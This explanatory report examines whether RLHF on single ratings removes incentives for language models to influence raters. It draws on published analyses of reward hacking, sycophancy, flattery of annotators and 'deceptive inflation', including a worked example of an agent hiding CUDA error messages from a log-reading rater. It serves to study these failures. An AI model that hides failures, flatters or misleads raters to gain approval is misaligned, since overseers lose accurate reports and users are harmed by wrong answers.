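# Whether rating replies one at a time frees language-model training from incentives to influence the rater

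## How training on single ratings works and why it is called a bandit problem

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to produce replies that people, or a model of their judgements, score highly. Developers use it to turn a system that continues text into an assistant that answers questions and follows instructions. Usually, each score is for a single reply and doesn't depend on what happens later in the conversation. Some people infer that such training gives a model no incentive to influence the rater, and this report examines whether they are right.

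Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot how long a landlord may keep a deposit after the lease ends. The model answers thirty days, cites a section of a statute and lists the steps for a complaint. The limit where the tenant lives is fourteen days. The rater (whoever judges a reply) has three minutes and no legal training. The answer reads well and appears to have a source, so the rater approves it, and the wrong answer enters the training data with a good rating. This rater is an annotator, someone paid to judge replies, but users, the people who use the product, can also act as raters.

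### From comparisons to a reward model

Training starts from a pretrained model, which has learned from a large amount of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT, a family of models that preceded ChatGPT, using a sequence of steps that became standard. In the first step, supervised fine-tuning, annotators wrote example answers and the developers trained the pretrained model to imitate them on about 13,000 prompts. The later steps start from the resulting model.

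Next, the model generated between four and nine replies (each denoted y) to each prompt x, and an annotator ranked them from best to worst. A ranking of four replies contains six pairs and a ranking of nine contains 36, so about 33,000 prompts gave the developers far more comparisons than prompts, each showing which of two replies to the same prompt the annotator ranked higher.

A comparison is not yet a score. To get from one to the other, researchers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for the odds that one item beats another. In the notation of Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, slightly simplified, it reads:

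P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / [exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

The left side is the probability that a rater who sees prompt x prefers the first reply to the second. The number r(x, y) stands for how good reply y is as an answer to x, exp is the exponential function, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. Two replies with equal scores each win half the time. A lead of one point gives the better reply a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of two points gives it 88%. Only the difference matters: add ten to every score and the predictions stay the same. (Ouyang and colleagues fixed the zero point by giving the annotators' own example answers an average score of 0.)

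Nobody observes r directly, so the developers train a second network, the reward model, to estimate it. The reward model takes in a prompt and a reply and outputs one number. Ouyang and colleagues made theirs by removing the final layer, which normally produces the next token, from a fine-tuned language model and training the network to output a score instead. For each pair of replies, the training loss is −log σ(r(x, winner) − r(x, loser)). The loss is about 0.13 if the network scores the winner two points above the loser, and about 2.13 if it scores the winner two points below. Training adjusts the network's parameters to reduce this loss. In the tenant's case, if annotators regularly prefer the crisp thirty-day answer to a hedged and correct one, the crisp answer ends up with the higher r.

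The InstructGPT annotators agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons. Reward models predicted the preferences of the annotators who supplied their training data about 72% of the time, and those of other annotators about 70% of the time. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, recommend treating such a model as a target for optimisation and not as an accurate representation of human values.

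### Optimising the replies

With a reward model in hand, the developers adjust the language model so that its replies score higher. Reinforcement learning has a term for the thing under adjustment: the policy, written π, which assigns a probability π(y | x) to every possible reply y to prompt x. The aim is to find the policy that makes this quantity as large as possible:

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

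E[r(x, y)] is the expected score, averaged over prompts x from the training set and replies y that the current policy generates. π₀ is the starting model. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the current policy has moved from the starting model. It is the average of log(π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)) over the current policy's replies. The coefficient β sets how strongly the objective penalizes that movement. If β is 0.1 and the current policy makes a reply ten times as likely as the starting model did, the penalty subtracts about 0.23 from that reply's score, because the natural logarithm of ten is about 2.3.

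Training includes the penalty because the reward model is only an estimate. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that a policy that maximises the learned score alone may exploit the reward model's errors. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means raising the training reward without improving, or while worsening, what the reward was meant to measure. Xiong and colleagues mention models that pad their replies with pleasing but irrelevant words because the reward model scores them highly. They also point out that a policy trained only to maximise a "safety" score would tend to decline every question. The penalty keeps the policy near a model that writes sensible text, but it uses no information about which high scores are mistaken.

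The objective has an exact solution, which shows what the training pushes towards. Gao, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Regressing the Relative Future*, use a general version of it. For single replies it reduces to:

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. The ideal policy multiplies the starting model's probability for each reply by a factor that grows exponentially with the reply's score. If two replies are equally likely under the starting model and β is 0.5, a reply that scores one point higher becomes about seven times as likely as the other. Real training only approximates this solution, but it also favors replies with any feature that raises r, whatever the reason.

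No person reads the replies during this stage. Ouyang and colleagues ran it on about 31,000 prompts without human labels. The policy wrote a reply, a frozen reward model scored it, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusted the policy. The policy therefore optimises a fixed prediction of what annotators would say. The annotators did their reading earlier, mostly on replies from models that had gone through supervised fine-tuning only. However, developers can collect new comparisons from annotators on the latest policy's replies, fit a new reward model to them and train again. Ouyang and colleagues note that these steps can repeat indefinitely, and some of their own comparisons came from policies that had already been through reinforcement learning.

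### Who the raters are and what they see

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to annotate data for InstructGPT, through the freelancing site Upwork and the data-labelling company Scale AI. They had passed a screening test that checked, among other things, how well they spotted sensitive content and how closely their rankings matched the researchers'. They worked from written instructions and could ask the researchers questions in a shared chat room. Besides ranking replies, they could rate a reply's overall quality from 1 to 7 and flag faults such as made-up facts or a failure to follow the instruction.

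Most of the prompts came from customers trying out earlier versions of the model, and the annotators had to work out from the text alone what the customer wanted. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the annotator's reading and the customer's intention could differ. When criteria conflicted, the researchers had annotators put helpfulness to the user first while producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. An annotator in the tenant example would see the question and the candidate answers but would never learn whether the tenant got the deposit back.

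The feedback used in training has since become more varied. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, covers rankings, ratings of single replies, users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and judgements by AI models, which developers adopt partly because human labels are expensive. When raters see a conversation, they usually judge only the reply to the final prompt. OpenAI's *expanding on sycophancy* describes ChatGPT's training as supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning with reward signals from several sources. In a 2025 update, those sources included users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, according to a company account quoted in Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*. Although a thumbs-up comes from a user rather than an annotator, it can also serve as a rating of one reply.

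### One action, one score

The name "bandit" comes from the one-armed bandit, or slot machine. A gambler faces a row of machines, pulls one lever, collects any payout and chooses again. Pulling a lever doesn't change which machines the gambler faces next or what they will pay. In a contextual bandit, the learner first sees some information, called the context, that bears on which action is best. It then takes one action and receives one reward, and the episode ends.

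RLHF on single replies fits this description closely. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) and Xiong and colleagues both treat the prompt as the context and the entire reply as the action. Ouyang and colleagues call their own setup a bandit environment. It presents a customer's prompt, takes in the reply, returns the reward model's score and ends the episode. The horizon, the number of steps over which the learner adds up rewards when it credits an action, is one. Training runs through many thousands of these episodes and changes the policy along the way, but no reply receives credit for a score from another episode.

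A language model writes its reply one token at a time, so a 300-token reply can also be described as 300 actions. Researchers use both descriptions, and *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) moves freely between them. In the token-level description, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next token. The reward from the reward model is zero at every token until the last, which receives the score for the whole reply. Many implementations also apply a KL penalty at each token, and these penalties add up to the penalty for the full reply. The token-level description matters to engineers, who have to decide which tokens deserve the credit. The episode is still a single reply, though, because only the model's own text changes between tokens and nobody responds partway through.

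### Credit across a conversation

In multi-turn training the person does answer, and the mathematics has to include the answer. Gao and colleagues set it out as follows. The user sends a first message x₁ and the model replies with y₁. The user then sends x₂, which depends partly on chance and partly on everything said so far, and the exchange continues for H turns. Only at the end does a reward arrive, for the conversation as a whole. The value of a reply y at some point in the middle, after a transcript s, is then an expectation over everything that could follow:

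Q(s, y) = E[r(full conversation) | reply y after transcript s]

Computing this value requires averaging over what the user might write next, how the model would respond, and so on to the last turn. A reply therefore gets credit if it tends to lead the user to write messages that result in a high-scoring conversation. When H is 1, Q(s, y) is simply r(x, y), and the term for the user's next message disappears.

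Training can use long conversations and still be single-turn. Gao and colleagues describe a common shortcut in which developers treat everything before the last reply as one long prompt and optimise only that reply. The earlier turns, often written by another model, become fixed context, and the policy gets no credit for steering the conversation. They blame this treatment for language models' trouble planning long conversations, including their tendency not to ask for missing information. In the tenant's case, the best first reply may be "Which state do you live in?", but a rater who sees only that reply may mark it below a direct answer. With multi-turn credit, the question shares in the reward for the correct answer it makes possible.

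To test their method, Gao and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter language model in conversation with a 70-billion-parameter model that played the user. On long dialogues, the smaller model then did better as the assistant than the larger one did. An existing reward model supplied the reward and a second language model judged the results, so the experiment shows that training can assign credit across turns, but not how real users would respond.

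A user-reaction reward is a score the developer computes for a reply from the user's next message. The reply scores well if the tenant writes back "thanks, that settles it" and badly if the tenant writes "that can't be right".

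## The argument that a one-step reward removes the incentive to influence people

A user-reaction reward depends openly on what a person does after reading a reply. Training on single ratings has no such term, so it's tempting to conclude that it gives a model no incentive to influence anyone. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The episode ends with the rating, so a reply earns credit for that rating and for nothing that happens later.
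2. Influencing a person pays only through later rewards, for example because the person becomes easier to please.
3. Therefore, influencing a person does not pay.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, say that much the same reasoning is the intuition behind myopic training (training with a horizon of one). If a system influences people because this raises its future rewards, developers could prevent it by leaving future rewards out of the objective. Carroll and colleagues think myopic training is not enough, but part of the argument for it is correct.

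### What one-step credit rules out

In RLHF on single replies, the episode does end after one reply, by construction, and this removes one reason to influence people. Suppose one reply scores 5 and also flatters the rater so effectively that each of the next four replies scores 2 points more than it otherwise would. A plainer reply scores 6 and has no lasting effect. If training added up rewards over all five replies, the flattering reply would get credit for 13 points and the plainer one for 6. With one-step credit, they get 5 and 6, so training favors the plainer reply.

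Some kinds of influence also take too long to fit into one step. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, give the example of addiction. A recommender system (software that chooses which posts or videos to show) can't make someone addicted with one recommendation, but a capable system that optimises over many recommendations could gradually move a user towards addiction. If a form of influence takes at least ten steps, a system trained on one-step episodes can't carry it out during training, so training can't reinforce it.

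### The rater reads the reply before rating it

The premise that influencing the rater can raise only later rewards is false. A rater reads a reply before scoring it, and reading it changes what they believe, feel and notice, so a reply can affect its own score. In the tenant's case, the rater starts out not knowing how long a landlord may keep a deposit, so when they consider whether the thirty-day answer is right, their only belief on the matter comes from that answer. Reading the list of complaint steps may also take up the time they needed to check the figure. If the rater is the tenant, a compliment on their question may improve their mood before they rate the reply.

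In symbols, let θ be the rater's state of mind before reading and θ′ the state afterwards:

score = R(x, y, θ′), where θ′ depends on θ, x and y

The reply y affects the score both directly, as the text the rater judges, and through θ′, the rater's state when judging it. Both effects occur before the episode ends. When raters compare two replies, they read both before choosing, so a confident wrong answer can make a correct one look mistaken.

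A defender of the argument could limit the premise to influence whose benefits come after the rating. The argument would then be valid, but its conclusion would apply only to that kind of influence, and not to a reply that misleads the rater about the reply itself.

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) provides a formal test for this kind of indirect effect. It uses causal influence diagrams, in which arrows run from a decision to the variables it affects and on to the utility, the quantity the system tries to maximise. In one example, a system chooses between political and apolitical posts. The posts affect the user's opinion, and both affect how often the user clicks. There is only one decision, yet the diagram contains the path posts → opinion → clicks. Everitt and colleagues analyse only single decisions and note that this setting covers contextual bandits, the class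 of problems to which RLHF on single replies belongs. The corresponding path for RLHF is reply → rater's state → score.

They say that a system has an instrumental control incentive on a variable X if it can affect its utility by way of X. The test compares two expectations under an optimal policy:

E[U_{X_d}] ≠ E[U] for some alternative decision d

U is the utility that the policy's actual decision produces. U_{X_d} is the utility that the same decision would produce if X took the value it would have had under decision d, while the decision's effects that don't run through X stayed the same. Suppose that the crisp thirty-day answer is the highest-scoring reply available and that raters approve it 80% of the time, but would approve the same text only 50% of the time if they held the beliefs they would have had after reading a hedged and correct answer. The expected values of U and U_{X_d}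 then differ, so there is an instrumental control incentive on the rater's beliefs even though the horizon is one.

No person reads the replies while the policy trains against a frozen reward model, so at that stage the policy can't raise its score by changing a rater. But the reward model learned from ratings people gave after reading replies, so its scores reflect whatever effect those replies had on them. Carroll and colleagues (2024) therefore trace the incentive to influence people to the step in which developers train the reward model. They add that when annotators judge a conversation they didn't take part in, the direct incentive is to influence the annotators, not the person in the conversation.

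### Four claims about incentives

People who disagree about whether RLHF creates "incentives to influence" may be making different claims. They may mean that the objective rewards influence, that the optimal policy influences people, that training finds such a policy, or that the model intends the influence. None of these claims implies the next.

A reply can affect its rating by changing the rater's state, which supports the claim about the objective. Carroll and colleagues (2023) say, informally, that an incentive for a behaviour exists if the behaviour increases the reward during training. By this standard, the objective rewards misleading confidence whenever a confident tone gets a wrong answer more approval. The incentive grows with the system's power over people. If raters checked every figure against the statute, a confident tone would hardly change the score.

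Whether the optimal policy misleads people depends on which answers the model is able to write. Suppose raters approve a hedged correct answer 50% of the time, a confident wrong answer 80% of the time and a clear correct answer 90% of the time. A model that can write the clear correct answer gets the most approval by doing so, but one that lacks the information for it gets more approval with the confident wrong answer than with the hedged correct one.

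Carroll and colleagues (2024) define an objective as creating an incentive for influence if every optimal policy changes how the person's evaluations develop, compared with doing nothing. This definition includes influence that is only a side effect. They give the example of an objective that rewards only randomness, where the best policy acts at random and may happen to change people. Under Everitt and colleagues' test, this objective would create no incentive to influence people, because the reward doesn't depend on them. The broader definition is more useful for predicting what will happen to people, though the narrower one helps explain why it happens.

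Training may also fail to find the optimal policy because of insufficient data, too little training, limited capacity or convergence to a local optimum (Carroll et al., 2023). On the other hand, a model can manipulate people without any incentive from RLHF, by imitating the many examples of manipulation in its pretraining text. So even if a formal argument shows that training rewards misleading replies, experiments are needed to measure how often trained models produce them.

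Intention requires more than an incentive. In *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024), Ward, MacDermott and colleagues distinguish intention, which concerns an agent's reasons for choosing its policy, from an instrumental control incentive, which concerns whether optimal policies would gain or lose by controlling a variable. Training could reinforce an authoritative tone simply because authoritative replies scored well, without the model representing a rater or planning to deceive one. Carroll and colleagues (2023) suggest that a possible test for intent is to change how the system's actions affect people and see whether it adapts to keep its influence, but they acknowledge that researchers have no agreed way to measure intent. The argument about one-step rewards concerns the objective, so an answer to it doesn't need to establish intent.

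### Informing, persuading and manipulating

Almost every useful reply changes the reader's beliefs. Carroll and colleagues mention a reinforcement-learning system that chooses the order of maths exercises. It has an incentive to change students' beliefs and would be useless without it. If developers removed every incentive to influence raters, they would also remove the reward for explaining things well. The important question is therefore which kinds of influence the training rewards.

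Carroll and colleagues describe manipulation along four dimensions: whether the system has an incentive to influence people, whether it intends to, whether the influence is covert, and whether it causes harm. They distinguish manipulation from persuasion and coercion by awareness and assent. A person who knows about the influence is being persuaded if they meaningfully agree to it and coerced if they don't. Manipulation probably requires the person to be at least partly unaware of the influence. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) draws a similar distinction. Persuasion can work through reasons a person is able to evaluate consciously, whereas manipulation often hides the influencer's intentions or exploits weaknesses in people's judgement. Informing someone is the simplest case, in which a reply gives them accurate grounds for a belief and they adopt it on those grounds.

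A clear and true explanation is easy to classify as informing, which developers want to reward. The reply tells the tenant that the limit is fourteen days, quotes the relevant sentence of the statute and explains how to count the days. It changes the rater's beliefs and raises the score, so it works through the rater's state just as the wrong answer does. But here the rater can see the grounds for the new belief and check them.

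A true but one-sided reply is harder to classify. In Carroll and colleagues' example, someone who wants to keep another person off a plane tells them about recent crashes. Every statement is true, but together they suggest that flying is more dangerous than it is. A reply to the tenant could do the same by describing only court cases that tenants won. The rater can read every sentence but can't see which cases the reply left out. Whether that makes the influence covert depends on how much a person must be unaware of, and Carroll and colleagues doubt that this question has a general answer. It's also hard to call the reply deceptive, because deception, as usually defined, requires that the deceiver intend to cause a belief they think is false, and nobody has established what the model intends.

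Flattery is hard to classify for a different reason. "What a thoughtful question" makes no claim about deposits, and the tenant can see that it's a compliment, but they may not notice that it has made them more generous towards the answer that follows. Flattery is therefore open if the tenant only has to be aware of the words, but often covert if they have to be aware of the effect on their rating. Appeals to emotion also aren't always manipulative. Carroll and colleagues point to graphic warnings about smoking, which may give people no new information and yet don't clearly count as manipulation. A tenant who asked for encouragement before a dispute with their landlord has arguably agreed to some warmth.

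A reply can get the same 6 out of 7 whether the rater learned something, gave in to a one-sided case or enjoyed a compliment. Raters can mark a reply down if they notice the one-sidedness or flattery, and they can be instructed to look for it. But this works only when they notice, and covert influence is by definition the kind that people tend to miss.

### Bob and the conspiracy content

Carroll and colleagues (2024) built a formal model of what happens when a system changes the person who evaluates it. They start from the Markov decision process, the standard model of sequential choice. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, probabilities of moving from one state to another, and a reward function. Their Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process replaces the single reward function with a family of them, written R_θ. The label θ stands for the person's cognitive state, which includes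 anything that affects their evaluations, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system's action can change θ as well as the outside world:

T(sₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁ | sₜ, θₜ, aₜ)

This is the probability that the world moves to state sₜ₊₁ and the person to cognitive state θₜ₊₁, given the current states and the action aₜ. A person's reward function here is whatever a good learning method would infer from their feedback while they are in state θ, so it includes the effects of moods and mistakes as well as lasting preferences.

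In the paper's main example, an AI system can show a man called Bob conspiracy content or do nothing. The content turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist. If the system does nothing, he returns to his natural state. Bob scores the content at −100 in his natural state and at +100 once influenced, so whether showing it is the better choice depends on which version of Bob does the scoring.

Carroll and colleagues first consider what they call real-time reward, in which Bob evaluates each action from the cognitive state he was in just before it:

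R_θ₀(s₀, a₀, s₁) + R_θ₁(s₁, a₁, s₂) + …

Bob starts in his natural state, so the first piece of content loses 100 points. Each later piece gains 100, because by then he is a conspiracy theorist. The total is −100 after one step, 0 after two and 100 after three. For any horizon longer than two, the best policy is to show the content at every step. For a horizon of one, the system does better not to show it. This version of the example fits the no-influence argument exactly, because the whole benefit of changing Bob comes after the step in which the system changes him.

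The result depends on when Bob makes his judgement. Carroll and colleagues also consider final reward, in which the person evaluates everything from their last cognitive state, and note that manipulating Bob is then optimal even at a horizon of one. The table below reworks their example to show why. It keeps their two scores and adds the assumption that doing nothing scores 0. In the last column, Bob judges each action after it has affected him.

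| Horizon | Total for doing nothing | Total for showing the content, judged before it affects Bob | Total for showing the content, judged after it affects Bob |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −100 | +100 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | +200 |
| 3 | 0 | +100 | +300 |

With the later judgement, the content scores 100 points higher in the first step than doing nothing does. Only the timing of the judgement has changed; the horizon, the actions and Bob's two sets of opinions are the same as before.

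Carroll and colleagues list the training of InstructGPT as similar both to final reward and to a myopic objective in which the person's current state judges each action. In Bob's case, the two give opposite answers at a horizon of one if he starts in his natural state. They warn that such comparisons depend on simplifying assumptions, including what counts as a timestep. But a rater has to read a reply before evaluating it, so for influence that works through reading, a judgement made after the reply is the better match for RLHF. Carroll and colleagues draw a similar conclusion from the comparison with final reward, expecting that, without special measures, RLHF may lead a model to win annotators over by flattering them, sounding authoritative or hiding information.

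Bob's conversion is much more drastic than any change an annotator usually undergoes in three minutes. The rater in the tenant's case keeps the same values and only acquires a false belief about a deposit. That belief reverses the judgement from "unsupported" to "correct", but we can't tell from the numbers in the example how large such effects are in practice. Carroll and colleagues offer their examples as proof that the failures are possible.

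They also point out that the mathematics doesn't show whether the influence is bad. The same structure and numbers could describe an AI personal trainer that nudges a tired user into feeling energetic. Many people would welcome that change, and the energetic user would endorse it, just as influenced Bob endorses the conspiracy content. Even with a shorter horizon, someone has to decide whose judgement should count.

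### Shorter and longer horizons

Researchers have disagreed about whether short horizons are safer. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020), and Carroll and colleagues (2023) favored keeping systems myopic to avoid incentives to influence people. Everitt and colleagues, however, gave an example in which a single step was enough to create such an incentive. Carroll and colleagues (2024) reconciled these views by separating the effects of changing the horizon.

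A shorter horizon limits what a system can do, as with addiction, and can also make influence less worthwhile. Changing a person often lowers reward at first, as Bob's first −100 shows, and a system with a short horizon may not collect enough later reward to make up for the loss. Carroll and colleagues prove a general result for simple cases in which the person has two possible reward functions, outcomes are deterministic, and the change is irreversible. If the average reward available after the influence is higher than the best average available without it, influence becomes optimal once the horizon is long enough. These results support using short horizons.

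However, a short horizon can also exclude the later harms of influence. Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with clickbait. A misleading headline earns more reward than ordinary news at first, but the user then loses trust in the recommendations and rewards fall. A recommender with a horizon of one shows the clickbait, while one with a longer horizon shows the news because its objective includes the later drop in reward. They report that YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

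The tenant's wrong answer has the same structure. The confident thirty-day figure gets a good rating now. Two weeks later, the landlord misses the legal deadline, but the tenant keeps waiting because the chatbot said thirty days, and the delay weakens the complaint. A reward that included the tenant's verdict at that point might penalize the answer heavily, but a rating given after three minutes can't account for the later harm. So a one-step reward removes the incentive for long campaigns of influence, but it also removes a possible penalty for misleading someone in a single reply. A longer horizon would help only if the harm eventually affected the reward, and many tenants would never discover the mistake or report it.

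Carroll and colleagues conclude that no choice of horizon is guaranteed to remove every incentive to influence people, and that a fully myopic system may also perform unacceptably badly at its job. In one case they constructed, influence first becomes possible at a horizon of two, first becomes optimal at six, and stops being optimal at sixteen. Several kinds of influence can also coexist. Lengthening a recommender's horizon might remove the incentive to use clickbait while creating one to encourage addiction.

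### Influence from one episode to the next

One-step training doesn't pass credit between episodes, but the same people take part in many episodes. An annotator who reads hundreds of replies from a model may get used to its style and start to prefer it, and the next reward model will learn from those changed preferences. Krueger and colleagues call it auto-induced distributional shift when an algorithm's own behaviour changes the data it later encounters. They consider a recommender that developers judge by how accurately it predicts clicks. Its accuracy can improve because it learns more about its users, which is what the developers want, or because its recommendations change the users in ways that make their clicks easier to predict.

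Krueger and colleagues call an incentive of this second sort hidden when the learner behaves as if it weren't there. Myopic training can hide such an incentive, but they warn that changing the learning algorithm or the training regime can reveal it again, even if the developers don't intend that.

Carroll and colleagues (2024) show how this could happen with video recommendations. Suppose a recommender always picks the video with the highest predicted watch time for the whole session. Each choice looks one-step, but the prediction accounts for everything the user and the recommender will do for the rest of the session. The developers deploy the system, retrain the predictor on data about how sessions turned out, and repeat. Carroll and colleagues prove that if the predictions are accurate enough, this loop converges to the same policy as reinforcement learning over the whole session. They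 caution that accurate predictions are hard to obtain and that real platforms are more complicated.

RLHF on single replies doesn't meet one assumption of that proof, because an annotator scores one reply and not the rest of a session. Repeated rounds of rating and retraining therefore don't automatically turn it into long-horizon training. But developers also make choices outside the training episodes. Writing about recommenders, Carroll and colleagues (2023) suggest that the outer cycle of retraining and adjusting settings could favor long-term manipulative strategies if these increase a company's profits. Similarly, a chatbot developer who trains several models on single ratings and releases the one that users return to most often would be selecting for lasting effects on users, even though no training episode rewarded those effects.

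## How a persuadable rater turns into reward for persuasion

Training on ratings rewards whatever raters approve, and raters approve some wrong replies. The simplest case has questions with right and wrong answers, like the tenant's, and a rater who either approves or rejects each reply. Let p be the model's accuracy, meaning the share of its replies that are right. Let a be the share of right replies that raters approve, and let f be the false positive rate, the share of wrong replies that raters judge to be right. Then:

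expected approval = p·a + (1 − p)·f

Suppose a model is right half the time (p = 0.5), and raters approve 80% of its right replies (a = 0.8) and 40% of its wrong ones (f = 0.4). Its expected approval is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.6. Approval rises if the model is right more often or if its wrong replies become more convincing. Each percentage point of accuracy adds a − f, or 0.4 of a point of approval, because a right reply replaces a wrong one that raters might have approved anyway. Each percentage point added to f adds 1 − p, or 0.5 of a point, because half the replies are wrong.

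If the wrong replies become more convincing and f rises from 0.4 to 0.65, approval rises to 0.725, although the model is right no more often than before. With f still at 0.4, the model would have to raise its accuracy from 50% to about 81% to reach the same approval. The change also lowers the reward for further accuracy, because a wrong reply now gets most of the approval that a right one would. Another point of accuracy adds only 0.15 of a point of approval, while another point of false approval still adds 0.5. If f reached 0.8, further accuracy would add nothing, because wrong replies would earn as much approval as right ones.

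These figures are illustrative, and others favor accuracy. An extra point of accuracy raises overall approval more than an extra point of false approval whenever a − f is larger than 1 − p, which happens when the model is mostly right and raters are good at telling right from wrong. If the model is 80% accurate and raters approve 95% of right replies and 10% of wrong ones, a point of accuracy adds 0.85 points to overall approval and a point of false approval adds 0.2.

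The two kinds of improvement may also differ in difficulty. With f at 0.65, training would have to gain more than three points of accuracy for each point of false approval for accuracy to be the better route. That may be easy if the model can already work out the answer and only has to be more careful. It's probably much harder if the model never learned the fourteen-day limit, because a rating doesn't contain the right figure. The rating can still reinforce a more assured tone.

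A persuasive tone can raise approval of right replies as well as wrong ones. If it raises both approval rates by ten points, expected approval rises by ten points at any level of accuracy. The difference between the two rates, a − f, stays the same, so training rewards the tone without weakening the reward for being right.

### Raters who see only part of what happened

A rater who reasons carefully may still have a high false positive rate, because they may lack the information that would expose a mistake. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses an AI system whose rater sees only traces of its actions, such as a log file. The system may take several steps, but the rater judges the whole episode once, at the end. The paper gives ChatGPT as an existing example, since users clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down on its answers without seeing the web pages it had read.

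Let s be the full course of events, G(s) its true value to the rater, and o(s) what the rater observes. The rater can't see s, so they form a belief B about which events could have produced the observation and judge by the average value under that belief:

G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | o(s)) · G(s′)

The sum is over every course of events s′ that the rater thinks possible. If the same events always produce the same observation, and the developers collect unlimited comparisons, standard RLHF learns G_obs instead of G, apart from a constant that makes no difference. Training therefore selects the policy whose results look best to the rater.

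In the paper's main example, the system has to install graphics-card drivers and may then try to install CUDA, a package that needs them. The rater reads only the log. The system can keep CUDA error messages out of the log by adding a short piece of code to the installation command. Installing the drivers is worth 1 point, a successful CUDA installation adds 10, and a failed one subtracts 5. Hiding a failure carries a further penalty, set here at 1 point. The CUDA installation succeeds half the time.

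If only the drivers appear in the log, the system may have stopped there, for a total of 1, or it may have tried CUDA, failed and hidden the error, for a total of −5. A rater who thinks these equally likely values the log at −2, which is better than the −4 total for an openly logged failure. The table gives the resulting averages, calculated from Lang and colleagues' formulas.

| What the system does | True average value | Average value to the rater |
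|---|---|---|
| Installs the drivers and stops | 1 | −2 |
| Also tries CUDA and logs any error | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Also tries CUDA and hides any error | 3 | 4.5 |

The best policy is to try CUDA and log any error, but RLHF selects the policy that hides errors. With these values, hiding errors looks better to the rater unless they believe there's more than a five-in-six chance that a silent log conceals a failure. In the approval formula, this corresponds to a high f. Careful reading can't reduce it, because a hidden failure and a harmless decision to stop leave the same log.

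Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. Their definition uses the overestimation error, which is the amount by which G_obs exceeds G, or zero if it doesn't. A policy shows deceptive inflation, relative to a reference policy, if it has a higher average overestimation error and looks better to the rater. The definition doesn't require an intention to deceive. Here, the rater overestimates each hidden failure by 3 points, and half the attempts fail, so the average error is 1.5. With open logging it is zero.

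A rater's incomplete view can also lead the system to do worse work in order to show that it is hiding nothing. Suppose that CUDA installs successfully only 10% of the time and that the rater is 90% sure a silent log hides a failure. The system should now install the drivers and stop, which is worth 1, but the rater values that at −4.4. Trying CUDA with open logging is worth only −2.5, but the rater values it correctly because the log shows that nothing was hidden, so RLHF selects it.

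This is overjustification, in which the system reduces the average underestimation error (the amount by which the rater undervalues what happened) but also lowers the true value, both relative to a reference policy. Lang and colleagues compare it to a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting going over last week's work, so the advisor is well informed but there is no time to plan the next steps.

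They prove that at least one of these failures must appear whenever the policy that looks best isn't truly best and the truly best policy doesn't look best. The proof starts from the fact that apparent value minus true value equals the average overestimation error minus the average underestimation error. Moving from the truly best policy to the one that looks best raises apparent value and lowers true value, so this difference grows, which requires overestimation to rise, underestimation to fall, or both.

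The theorem assumes that the rater chooses noisily but sensibly between options according to their expected value. Lang and colleagues regard this as optimistic, because real people have further weaknesses. They also leave out a problem central to the tenant's case, where the rater has little to go on except the language model's claims. In their setup, what the rater observes depends only on the environment, so the system can't simply claim that the installation went well.

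Developers could try to correct for what raters can't see. Lang and colleagues tested this in small simulations with an artificial rater whose beliefs they knew exactly. Standard RLHF chose a suboptimal policy in all four settings they reported. When the learning algorithm took the rater's beliefs into account, it found the best policy in three of them. But in the CUDA example above, the policy it chose still hid errors. A successful installation leaves the same log with or without the extra code, so the ratings can't show how much the rater values each kind of success separately. The correction also needs an accurate account of the rater's beliefs, which no developer has for real annotators.

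### How training amplifies a small preference

Even a slight preference among raters for persuasive replies can have a large effect on the trained model, because the optimal policy weights each reply by exp(r/β). Suppose two replies are equally good and equally likely under the starting model, but one sounds more certain and gets a reward 0.2 higher. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this difference means that raters choose the more certain reply about 55% of the time. With β at 0.1, the odds of the more certain reply rise from even to exp(0.2/0.1), or about 7.4 to 1, so the optimal policy gives it 88% of the time. Halving β to 0.05 makes the odds about 55 to 1.

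The exponential amplifies a preference for accuracy in the same way. If the less certain reply were the correct one, and raters' preference for correctness added 0.3 to its reward, it would lead by 0.1 overall. The policy would then favor it by about 2.7 to 1. Because the policy depends on the total reward, a bonus for tone does the most damage when raters can't tell which reply is correct.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, used this mathematics to study agreement with users' false beliefs. Sycophancy means telling people what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests. For a prompt that expresses a false belief, let A be 1 if a reply endorses the belief and 0 if it doesn't. The optimal policy's rate of agreement then differs from the starting model's by:

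change in agreement = Cov(A, exp(r/β)) / Z

Cov is the covariance over the starting model's replies, and Z is the average of exp(r/β) over the same replies. (The paper's β is the inverse of the one used here.) Agreement rises exactly when agreeing replies have a higher average exp(r/β) than the others.

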